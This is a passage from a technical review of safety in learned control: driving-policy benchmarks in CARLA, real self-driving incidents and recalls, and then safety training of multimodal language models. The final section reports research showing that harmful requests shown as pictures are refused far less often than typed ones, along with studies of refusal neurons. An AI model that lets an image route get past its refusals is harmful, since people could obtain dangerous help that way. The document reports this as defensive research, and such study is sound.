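A monitor that uses the same camera as the policy can be wrong for the same reason. Ahmed and colleagues' familiarity score also uses the policy's image encoder, and Seo and colleagues' networks use the world model's latent state. If the encoder discards a hazard, as happened with the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze, the monitor can't react to it either. A pedestrian hidden behind a van is even harder to detect, because the image shows an ordinary van and looks familiar.

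Such monitors can detect changes that badly mislead the perception system. In Yun and Azizan's camera test, the uncertainty scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly, even though the distance estimates were bad enough to cause collisions in 97% of trials. But the change was large, with both fog and a new shape. The result is good evidence that a monitor can detect obvious changes in appearance, but it doesn't show that one would detect a hazard missing from the camera image.

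For hidden or discarded hazards, the robot needs a sensor that fails for different reasons than its existing sensors do, such as an ultrasonic sensor to detect glass. An extra monitor also adds false alarms. If two monitors each stop 5% of harmless runs and either can stop the robot, together they stop between 5% and 10%.

A physical consistency check needs fewer resources. If the robot drives two metres straight towards a wall, the camera's distance estimate should fall by two metres. If it falls by only half a metre, the robot should slow down, whether or not the image looks familiar. But the check has to allow for errors in the robot's measurement of its own movement. With the 18% drift in Rober and colleagues' robot, that error would be 36 centimetres over two metres, so the check would miss smaller camera errors. It would also miss the constant 1.2-metre overestimate in the fog example,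 because subtracting one distance estimate from the other cancels it out. Detecting that overestimate requires at least one independent measurement of the distance to the wall.

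## Driving policies in simulation

Most of the robots so far had only a few things to avoid. A car in town traffic has to keep clear of many road users at once, obey signals and still reach its destination. Researchers often test driving policies in CARLA, an open simulator of urban driving, and most of the camera-based policies they test there learned by distillation. The teacher, which driving researchers call the expert, receives the exact position and speed of every road user, while the student has cameras, sometimes with lidar or radar as well. (CARLA's lidar scans the surfaces in the scene without labelling them, unlike the simulated lidar in Safety Gym.)

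A common teacher, PDM-Lite, is a program of hand-written rules. It plans a detailed path on the map, uses the exact positions and speeds of other road users to predict where they will be, and brakes when it predicts a collision.

The CARLA results below come from closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next. A student that brakes late ends up closer to the car in front and has to respond from there. In a test on recorded drives, the recording stays the same whatever the policy decides.

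### What the driving score measures

The usual measure in CARLA is

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

Route completion is the percentage of the route the car covers. The penalty starts at 1, and every infraction, such as a collision or running a red light, multiplies it by a factor below 1. The score therefore mixes task success with safety. If the factor were 0.6, a car that finished its route with one collision would score 60, the same as a car that stopped safely after 60% of the route.

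*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score can reward stopping early on long routes. With the same factor, a car that commits one infraction per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route scores 7.2 if it stops after two kilometres and 0.6 if it finishes.

Collision rates can also change much more than the driving score. *AlignDrive* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a camera-based policy choose its path first and then how far to travel along it. It also added imaginary vehicles to the training data and shortened the target distances so that the car would avoid them. On the Bench2Drive benchmark, the share of scenarios in which the car hit another moving vehicle halved, from 22.7% to 11.4%, while the driving score rose by only 7%, from 83.2 to 89.1.

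### A teacher that ignores what the student cannot see

The imitation gap that made the student drive too fast at the blind corner also occurs in CARLA. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three mismatches between teacher and student:

- **Visibility asymmetry:** the teacher reacts to road users that the student's sensors don't show.
- **Uncertainty asymmetry:** the teacher knows exact speeds and accelerations, so it can pass other vehicles with very little room. A student that has to estimate them can't safely do the same.
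- **Intent asymmetry:** the teacher follows a detailed route, while the student receives a single point somewhere ahead, which may not show when to change lanes.

A rewritten version of PDM-Lite, the teacher, relies less on things the student can't see. It ignores road users outside the student's camera view, with allowances for their size, the weather and the time of day, and considers only the traffic lights in view. Because the student isn't told the speed limit and seldom sees a sign, the teacher keeps to the limit or the typical speed of nearby vehicles, whichever is lower.

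The teacher follows three more rules to account for uncertainty. It brakes near visible hazards even if the exact calculation predicts no collision. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the oncoming vehicles as larger than they are.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained an existing student, TransFuser++, on the new teacher's drives, keeping the network and the amount of data the same. The student tended to steer hard towards its next route point, even through traffic, when the point lay in a neighbouring lane. So they later removed a small network that brought in this point at the last stage of planning, and gave the student the previous, current and next points instead of one.

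| Driver | Longest6 v2 score | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the original teacher | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student of the restricted teacher | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| The same, without the late network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| The same, with three route points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Final system | 62 | 95.2 |
| Original teacher | 73 | 97.0 |
| Restricted teacher | 73 | 96.8 |

The restricted teacher added 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 but only 1.4 on Bench2Drive. Route length may explain much of this difference, because Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres and Bench2Drive has 220 of about 150 metres. Suppose a car finishes every route but commits an infraction every 500 metres on average, and each infraction multiplies its score for that route by 0.6. Its average score would be about 89 on the short routes and 20 on the long ones. With 700 metres between infractions, the scores would rise to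 about 92 and 32, so the same improvement in driving adds about four times as many points on the long routes.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the teacher became easier to copy without becoming a better driver. Its driving scores support this, but other measures are less clear. The share of Bench2Drive routes that the teacher finished without an infraction rose from 92.3% to 96.6%. On Longest6 v2, it earned the same score while completing 93% of the distance instead of 100%, which suggests that it incurred smaller penalties. So the student may have improved partly because it was copying a safer driver.

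They also counted infractions per 100 kilometres, with separate counts for collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. Infractions generally fell with each change, but route deviations rose because the student no longer steered sharply back towards its route point after going off course.

### The final system and its sensors

Nguyen and colleagues' final system used 73 hours of driving instead of 40, a larger image network, and three cameras with lidar and radar. Its Bench2Drive score was within two points of the teacher's, but it either did not finish or committed an infraction on 13.2% of routes, about four times the teacher's 3.4%.

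They compared sensor sets using a smaller image network:

| Sensors | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive success | Longest6 v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cameras | 91.6 | 79.5% | 43 |
| Six cameras and radar | 94.2 | 85.3% | 52 |
| Six cameras and lidar | 94.7 | 85.6% | 52 |
| Six cameras, lidar and radar | 95.0 | 84.3% | 54 |
| Three cameras, lidar and radar | 94.7 | 82.1% | 57 |

Adding either radar or lidar to the cameras eliminated nearly 30% of the failures on Bench2Drive. Adding both helped little more, and the differences between using six cameras and three were within the variation between training runs. A sensor that measures distance evidently provides information that this student doesn't get from six camera views.

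The students had trained in the towns used for these tests. Nguyen and colleagues tested the system in an unfamiliar town by withholding all training data from Town13, where routes average 12.4 kilometres and contain about 100 traffic scenarios each. They adjusted the penalty for distance so that stopping early would not raise the score. The system's adjusted score was 4.0, compared with 14.7 for a version that had trained in Town13 and 58.5 for PDM-Lite.

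The car completed 40% of the distance in the unfamiliar town and 72% in the familiar one, with about the same average penalty factor (0.22 and 0.20). The similar factors are weak evidence that the car drove as safely in the unfamiliar town, because the mildest penalties there must have come mainly on routes where it didn't get far. If the penalties had been unrelated to the distance completed, the score there would have been about 8.7 (40% times 0.22), but it was 4.0.

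### The same road with one thing changed

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much policies depend on familiar scenes, using 100 pairs of short routes built in Town13. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something that the standard CARLA scenarios lack, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an animal crossing the road. Wu and colleagues later ran their own policy on the same pairs.

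| Policy | Input | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Score, familiar | Score, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| UniAD | Cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 47.5 | 44.0 |
| Orion | Cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 53.0 | 51.2 |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| SimLingo | Camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 82.6 | 71.7 |
| AlignDrive | Cameras | 80.0% | 62.0% | 76.0 | 71.4 |
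| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 83.3 | 75.4 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 87.8 | 73.3 |
| Hand-written rules | Exact positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 95.6 | 94.0 |

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned policies, whose success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value, while their driving score fell by only 8.6%. The rule-based driver's results hardly changed, but the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its results therefore show that a driver can solve these scenarios, but not that rules handle unfamiliar ones better than learned policies do.

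PlanT 2.0 lost the largest share of its successes, although it receives the exact position of every object. Poor perception can't explain its failures.

The next table shows the results by type of change. The metric is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate, so it is zero whenever no route succeeds.

| Policy | Steer round something | Slow down or stop | Do something not seen in training | Ignore something harmless |
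|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | −1% | −10% | −31% | +4% |
| UniAD | +84% | +5% | −68% | −5% |
| Orion | +48% | −10% | −34% | −8% |
| HiP-AD | −27% | −6% | −47% | +4% |
| SimLingo | −32% | −9% | −64% | −6% |
| TransFuser++ | −31% | −8% | −44% | −2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | −44% | −6% | −60% | −14% |

(UniAD and Orion started from only about 7 and 23 out of 100 in the steering scenarios, so their large gains mean little.)

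The biggest drops, in the third column of figures, come from scenarios that include a completely blocked road, where the car must wait, and pedestrians walking along the car's lane. The matching familiar route usually contains no hazard, so these drops combine the effect of an unfamiliar hazard with that of having any hazard to deal with. The steering scenarios better isolate the effect of unfamiliarity because their familiar routes have a comparable obstacle, such as a normally parked car or an ordinary construction site.

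### Objects that the sensors registered

The four best policies in Gerstenecker and colleagues' tests scored between 11 and 23 out of 100 on the combined measure when unfamiliar obstacles stood in the lane. Some of the collisions involved objects that the sensors had picked up. In one example, TransFuser++'s lidar points clearly showed the obstacle, but the policy did not mark anything there. In another, the policy correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed.

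None of the four policies succeeded when a wall blocked the road. Most of the walls carried a full-size picture of a road, and SimLingo planned to drive into the picture. TransFuser++ also failed, even though it uses lidar, which can't register a picture of a road as open space.

At construction sites, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when the experimenters removed the main warning sign, and PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero when they left the sign and removed the cones. These policies had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a particular arrangement of objects rather than to an obstruction, much as a camera policy can learn to avoid anything blue. Giving a policy exact object positions doesn't prevent this if the training scenes always use the same arrangement.

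The policies did much better when they only had to brake for something that looked different. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted more reliably to deer and zebras, which have long legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. But braking for pedestrians crossing the road did not carry over to driving behind pedestrians walking along it. SimLingo collided in 87% of the latter cases, often while its language output described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

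Some of the new infractions were not dangerous. When stop signs had snow or stickers on them, the share of scenarios in which SimLingo committed a stop-sign infraction rose from 6% to 33%, mainly because it stopped too far before the line.

### Work zones in three kinds of weather

In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 76 work zones in CARLA and tested driving policies in each on a clear day, at dusk in fog and at night in a storm. They compared SimLingo and TransFuser++, which they had not trained on these work zones, with two versions of their own policy, BF++, which they had trained on similar ones.

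| Policy | Score, clear | Score, fog | Score, storm | Success | Collisions in 228 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF++, camera and lidar | 68.7 | 64.3 | 60.6 | 33.3% | 47 |
| BF++, camera | 66.3 | 63.8 | 58.4 | 30.3% | 47 |
| SimLingo | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.3 | 38.2% | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 25.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 1.3% | 261 |

Bad weather lowered the BF++ scores by about eight points and made almost no difference to the other two. TransFuser++ did just as badly in clear weather, averaging more than one collision per run and completing only half of the distance. It scores about 84 on Bench2Drive. The comparison is rough because the routes differ, but the layout of the road seems to affect this policy far more than the weather does.

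SimLingo had the most successful runs, yet it collided about 50% more often than either BF++ version. But in both BF++ versions, a separate lidar with a fixed braking rule controls the speed, so even the "camera" version does not rely on its camera to stop for obstacles. The collision counts therefore don't show that BF++ learned to avoid collisions better. The fusion version's lead over SimLingo in driving score could also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.9 to +13.0.

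### Adapting to corrupted images while driving

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tested whether a policy can adjust to bad images during the drive, without labels or retraining. Their method makes a small change to the network after each image to reduce

uncertainty of the detections + (predicted position − actual position)²

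The predicted position is where the policy's previous plan put the car at this moment. If the plan was wrong, the way the network processes the scene may need correcting. The method changes only a small set of scaling weights (in UniAD, 30,208 of 131.8 million total weights) and undoes any change that doesn't reduce the position error.

Most of the tests were open-loop. Six policies planned the next three seconds of driving from recordings of real drives in the nuScenes dataset, whose images had been severely and artificially corrupted. A planned path counted as a collision if it would have hit another road user, but the car followed its recorded path whatever the policy planned, so a bad plan could not put it in a more dangerous situation. Recovery is the share of the performance lost to corruption that adaptation restored.

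| Corruption | Path error recovered, average | Collision increase recovered, average | UniAD collision rate, before adaptation | UniAD collision rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 36.4% | 30.0% | 0.95% | 0.72% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% | 0.97% | 0.84% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% | 0.33% | 0.32% |

UniAD's collision rate was 0.29% on clean images. Fog and brightness changes did little harm, so adaptation had little to correct. Snow more than tripled the collision rate, and adaptation reversed only about a fifth of that increase.

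More accurate paths were not always safer. When Fang and colleagues removed the uncertainty term, adaptation to noise recovered 20.2% of UniAD's path error but left its collision rate slightly higher than with no adaptation. The method also stopped improving UniAD's path accuracy when the car's measured position and heading had large errors.

A real change of city also raised the collision rate. A policy trained only in Boston had a collision rate of 0.01% there and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. Adaptation lowered the Singapore rates to between 0.06% and 0.47%.

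Fang and colleagues also ran a small closed-loop test with pixel noise, using five policies on ten CARLA routes each. Of the 50 runs in each condition, 18 had collisions with clean images, 33 with noise, and 28 with noise and adaptation. Adaptation therefore undid a third of the increase, but this may be optimistic because, where the researchers had tried several settings, they reported the one with the best adapted driving score. Adaptation raised SparseDriveV2's score from 40.6 to 45.3, but the policy still collided on eight of its ten routes. The test did not include fog or snow.

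### Poor teachers or familiar routes

Designers can correct a badly chosen teacher in the simulator, but on Longest6 v2, restricting the teacher closed only 23% of the roughly 50-point gap between the original student and its teacher. Changes to the student's route information closed another 16%, and the larger network, extra data and additional sensors together closed a further 39%. The teacher's share may be smaller than 23% if the new teacher was also a safer driver.

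A better teacher would probably help less with the failures in Fail2Drive. PlanT 2.0 already receives exact positions, so hiding information from its teacher would correct little. Wu and colleagues' changes halved collisions on familiar routes and gave their policy the highest success rate of any learned policy on the changed routes, but it still lost 22.5% of its successes when the scene changed, almost the same share as TransFuser++. These policies seem to have learned to avoid things more narrowly than their high scores on familiar routes suggest.

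If the training data never showed a car waiting at a blocked road, a teacher could easily demonstrate it. The demonstrations would help with blocked roads, but they would help in other situations that nobody thought to include only if the student learned from them to stop for anything in its way.

Nguyen and colleagues' teacher brakes near any visible hazard, which might encourage such a general habit. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested TransFuser++ but not the system Nguyen and colleagues developed from it. Running that system on the same pairs of routes would show whether a more cautious teacher reduces the 22% loss or only raises both scores.

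## Perception failures in vehicles on public roads

Gerstenecker and colleagues could run the same CARLA route twice with only one thing changed. Nobody can do that with a real accident, so investigators work from the vehicle's logs, its recordings and the company's documents. These can show whether the sensors missed the hazard, the software mistook it for something else, or the car recognised the situation and broke the rule anyway. In the last case, perception did not fail, and a better sensor would probably not have helped.

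Public records rarely show which parts of a system the company trained and which it programmed. These records are therefore better evidence of how perception errors lead to accidents than of how learned constraints fail.

### A pedestrian whose track kept restarting

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its case page, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes a dry road lit by street lamps and an operator in the driver's seat.

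The car combined radar, lidar and a camera, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. NBC Boston gives the car's speed as about 40 mph, so she was roughly 100 metres away when radar detected her. A car braking at 6 m/s² can stop from that speed in 27 metres.

The software could label only objects near a crosswalk as pedestrians. Instead, it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". A wrong label did not have to be fatal, because a car should also brake for a bicycle moving into its lane. But *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the system restarted its tracking each time the label changed.

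Suppose someone was 5 metres from the lane a second ago and is 3.6 metres from it now. Those two positions give a speed of 1.4 m/s, so the person will reach the lane in about 2.6 seconds. If the software discards the older position, it can't calculate a speed or predict that the person will cross. Uber's software kept discarding Herzberg's earlier positions, although the sensors had detected her repeatedly.

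The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The vehicle was then about 21 metres away, too close to stop, but full braking could have slowed it to below 20 mph. However, WNYC reports that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. The perception failure left too little time to stop, and a separate design decision made a late response less effective.

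It is unclear from the excerpts whether the link between pedestrians and crosswalks was learned. *Blind Spot* describes it as a feature that a model used for classification, which sounds like the two-input network that learned to recognise hazards by their colour. The NTSB report, as quoted by Fortune (2019), says that the system's design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, which sounds more like an omission by its designers. The effect on the road would have been the same in either case.

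Uber later put two operators in each car, trained them better, improved the detection and tracking of pedestrians and cyclists, and enabled automatic emergency stops, according to Short (2019).

### A frontal impact classified as a side impact

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres).

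Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, and its report includes a redacted 86-page technical analysis (Koopman, 2024). The engineering firm Exponent did the technical work and found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The taxi could not have predicted the first collision, and it slowed only slightly before the second.

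The perception failure came afterwards. When the woman fell, most of her body except her legs was out of the lidar's view (Carrier Management, 2024). A wide-angle camera on the left side still showed her feet and lower legs. The system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, according to Electrek (2024). It also classified the frontal impact as a side impact.

Pulling over may be sensible after a side impact with another car because it clears the road, but the taxi had hit a person and should have stayed where it was. Cruise's software applied a reasonable rule to the wrong facts, like a safety filter working from a wrong estimate of the robot's position. A map error also made the taxi wrongly register that it was not yet in the outermost lane, but CarExpert reports that this was not a leading cause.

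The taxi had tracked a pedestrian until impact. Software that kept this track after losing sight of her could have inferred that she was probably under the car. Lidar could no longer detect most of her, but her position just before the impact and the camera's view of her legs were both useful evidence.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the company's description of the defect, quoted by the US road safety agency NHTSA, a "Collision Detection Subsystem" could make the car pull over after some collisions when it should have remained stationary, such as when a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. It is unclear from the quoted description whether the subsystem was learned or programmed.

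### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a human driver to supervise it. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating four crashes involving FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine by March 2026, one of them fatal.

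Tesla's cars are supposed to avoid hitting other road users and to warn the driver in time when the cameras can't see well. The warning comes from a run-time monitor called the degradation detection system. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect ordinary conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

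These are perception failures, but NHTSA's summary doesn't show whether the cameras failed to capture the vehicles ahead or the software overlooked vehicles that were visible in the images. Better software could have helped only if the vehicles were visible. The monitor used the same cameras, so the glare that hid a vehicle could also have affected the warning.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also says its "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had received it or when.

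Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA upgraded the case that month to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, a step that typically precedes a recall. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August. On 5 December 2026, the AI-generated article *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* from the Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录 (2026) still described the investigation as open.

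NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the training, validation and test data behind two versions of the monitor, including the number of examples with fog, glare and dust. It also asks for the threshold and for counts of correct and incorrect warnings. These requests suggest that at least part of the monitor is a trained classifier with a threshold, but they don't establish how much of the rest of FSD is learned.

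A threshold that gives fewer false alarms also misses more dangers, as in Seo and colleagues' safety filter. NHTSA asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking and slowdowns caused more missed detections. A correct detection also does little good if the driver doesn't notice the warning, and NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

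### What Waymo's cars recognised

Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, lidar and radar. The company's recalls in 2025 and 2026 cover several failures that better sensors might not have prevented.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Where the fault lay, as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Detection or response |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Response |
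| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flood water | Response |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Recognition, priorities or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Recognition and response |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer's signal | Officer briefly hidden |

The school-bus recall is the clearest case of a car that recognised the situation but broke the rule. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then calculated that they were blocking the bus and prioritised moving out of its way over waiting.

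The sensors had detected the bus, and the software responded to it correctly at first. The change in prediction then made two rules conflict, and the car followed the wrong one. It is unclear from the filing whether the prediction method was learned, but the case shows that updating one component can make a car break a rule it previously obeyed.

Waymo had updated the cars by 17 November 2025 so that the duty to wait took priority. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This shows that the problem continued, but not that it became more frequent, because the behaviour had existed for only about two months before the update was complete.

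The flood recall followed a similar failure on 20 April 2026. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places likely to flood. These measures don't change how the cars respond to the water. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report.

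The other recalls are harder to classify as failures of perception or of response. Waymo's cars hit chains and gates at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, without separating the two. Waymo says a software update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions.

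The evidence from the construction-zone recall differs by city. In Phoenix, six cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them, which was a perception failure. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Bay Area cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both, so those incidents may not have been perception failures. The remedy addressed both possible causes, and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down is a sensible response to uncertain perception because the car doesn't have to be sure it is in a construction zone.

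Even so, at least eight more Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Waymo then changed its software so that its cars would encounter such lanes less often, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more entered lanes closed off with cones a few days later. California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It was still developing a remedy when it announced the recall.

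The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the car moved because it could no longer see the officer, even though the signal still applied, its mistake resembled those of the Uber and Cruise cars, which also failed to use what they had sensed earlier. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

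NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Claims Journal's report gives no cause, so that accident can't yet be counted as a perception failure.

### Cameras alone or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that sensors can contradict each other and that the resulting confusion is more dangerous than relying on one type. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla also developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, then abandoned it, judging that it added more noise than useful information. The company relies instead on vision software trained on data from a very large number of cars.

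The accidents in Tempe and San Francisco provide some support for this argument, since they show that a car with expensive sensors can still be dangerous. Both cars had lidar, and the Uber car's radar detected Herzberg in plenty of time. The extra sensors did not help when the Uber car's software changed its labels for her, or when the San Francisco car's software ignored a pair of legs that a camera had picked up. Waymo's cars also drove past school buses they had recognised.

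The best evidence against relying on cameras alone is that Tesla's nine crashes happened in glare, fog or dust, which degrade camera images but affect radar much less. Nguyen and colleagues' policy also failed less often in CARLA when it had radar or lidar as well as cameras. Neither result shows that radar would have prevented the crashes, but radar could probably have detected at least some of the vehicles that FSD lost track of or never detected.

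Musk acknowledged in private messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which retells a report by Electrek. He objected at the time that no available radar was good enough. Chinese manufacturers use lidar as a backup for cameras, and cost is becoming less of an obstacle. 试驾备忘录 reports that lidar units now cost thousands of yuan and are fitted to cars in the 100,000-yuan class.

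Conflicting sensor readings are a real difficulty, but removing radar also removes information, and in fog the radar might be the sensor that is right. A direct test would compare otherwise similar cars with and without radar in the same poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests in such conditions from before and after the change to cameras, and for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests a safety benefit, but it does not show how many crashes radar would prevent.

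### From accident counts to crash rates

None of these cases shows how often perception fails. To calculate a crash rate, an investigator divides the number of crashes by the distance driven:

crash rate = number of crashes / miles driven

To calculate a crash rate, the crashes and miles have to cover the same cars, roads and conditions. A hypothetical nine crashes in fog, dust and glare would be 0.9 per million miles if the cars had driven 10 million miles in those conditions, and 0.09 if they had driven 100 million. Dividing the nine crashes by the 3.2 million cars in the Tesla investigation would not give a rate per mile, because some cars may have used FSD every day and others hardly at all.

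NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for separate figures for fog and clear weather. NHTSA also thinks that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. Because a driver supervises FSD, any crash rate would measure the combined safety of the software and the driver, not how often the software would crash on its own.

Waymo's cars have no driver, which makes the comparison with human drivers more direct. Waymo says its technology outperforms statistically comparable human benchmarks and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries. Claims Journal reports this without figures and doesn't explain how Waymo chose the benchmarks. A fair benchmark would use human crashes per mile on similar roads and count the same kinds of crash, including minor ones that human drivers often don't report.

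Showing that a type of crash is rare requires a very large driving distance. If cars drive n miles without that type of crash, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n per mile. To show that it happens less than once in 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without one. A company can therefore establish a low rate of minor injuries much sooner than a low rate of deaths.

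An injury rate also leaves out constraint violations that cause no harm. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the school-bus defect between 25 September and 14 November 2025 but no collisions, so these violations would not have changed its injury rate. Measuring how well the cars obey the rule would require dividing the number of violations by the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the filing gives neither that rate nor the number of buses Waymo's cars encountered.

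## Language models trained for safety in text and then given images or real systems

Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests, and most of this training uses written requests. Many of these models now also accept images and speech, and some can act on computer systems, so a rule learned from one kind of input must again hold for another. There is no cost limit in this setting, and the closest equivalent to a constraint violation is a harmful response. A model that also refuses harmless requests is like a robot that stays safe by hardly moving.

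The comparison with robots has an important limit, because a robot's camera may not show the hazard at all, whereas a picture of a harmful request usually contains enough information for the model to refuse.

### How a language model takes in an image

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and processes all the lists together. To add vision, developers attach an image encoder, which turns patches of an image into similar lists, and train the combined model on images paired with text. The encoder solves the format problem that kept the small robot's lidar policy from accepting camera images. The training teaches the model to describe images and answer questions about them, but it doesn't ensure that a picture of a weapon affects the model's refusals in the same way as the word does.

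In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons responsible for refusal in ten models that accept images. They set each candidate neuron to its average value on harmless requests and measured whether the model became less likely to start its answer with a refusal. For written requests, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, and disabling them lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points. For pictures, they found at most nine per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect. The models refuse many harmful pictures, so the mechanism behind those refusals is probably spread over many more neurons.

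A model may still be able to use the refusal behavior it learned from text when a picture fails to trigger it. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between written requests it refused and risky pictures it answered. Adding this difference while the model processed such pictures made it more likely to refuse them. It also made the model more likely to refuse harmless pictures, though much less so when they added it at certain layers.

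### The same request in words and in pictures

Li and colleagues gave the ten models 472 harmful requests in several forms. In one form, the model received the request as typed text. In two others, it received an image and a neutral typed instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. The image contained either the written request or a picture of the harmful subject. The table shows the refusal rates of five models and the average for all ten.

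| Model | Typed request | Request written in an image | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning version | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, reasoning version | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |
| Average of ten models | 92.6% | 87.5% | 65.3% |

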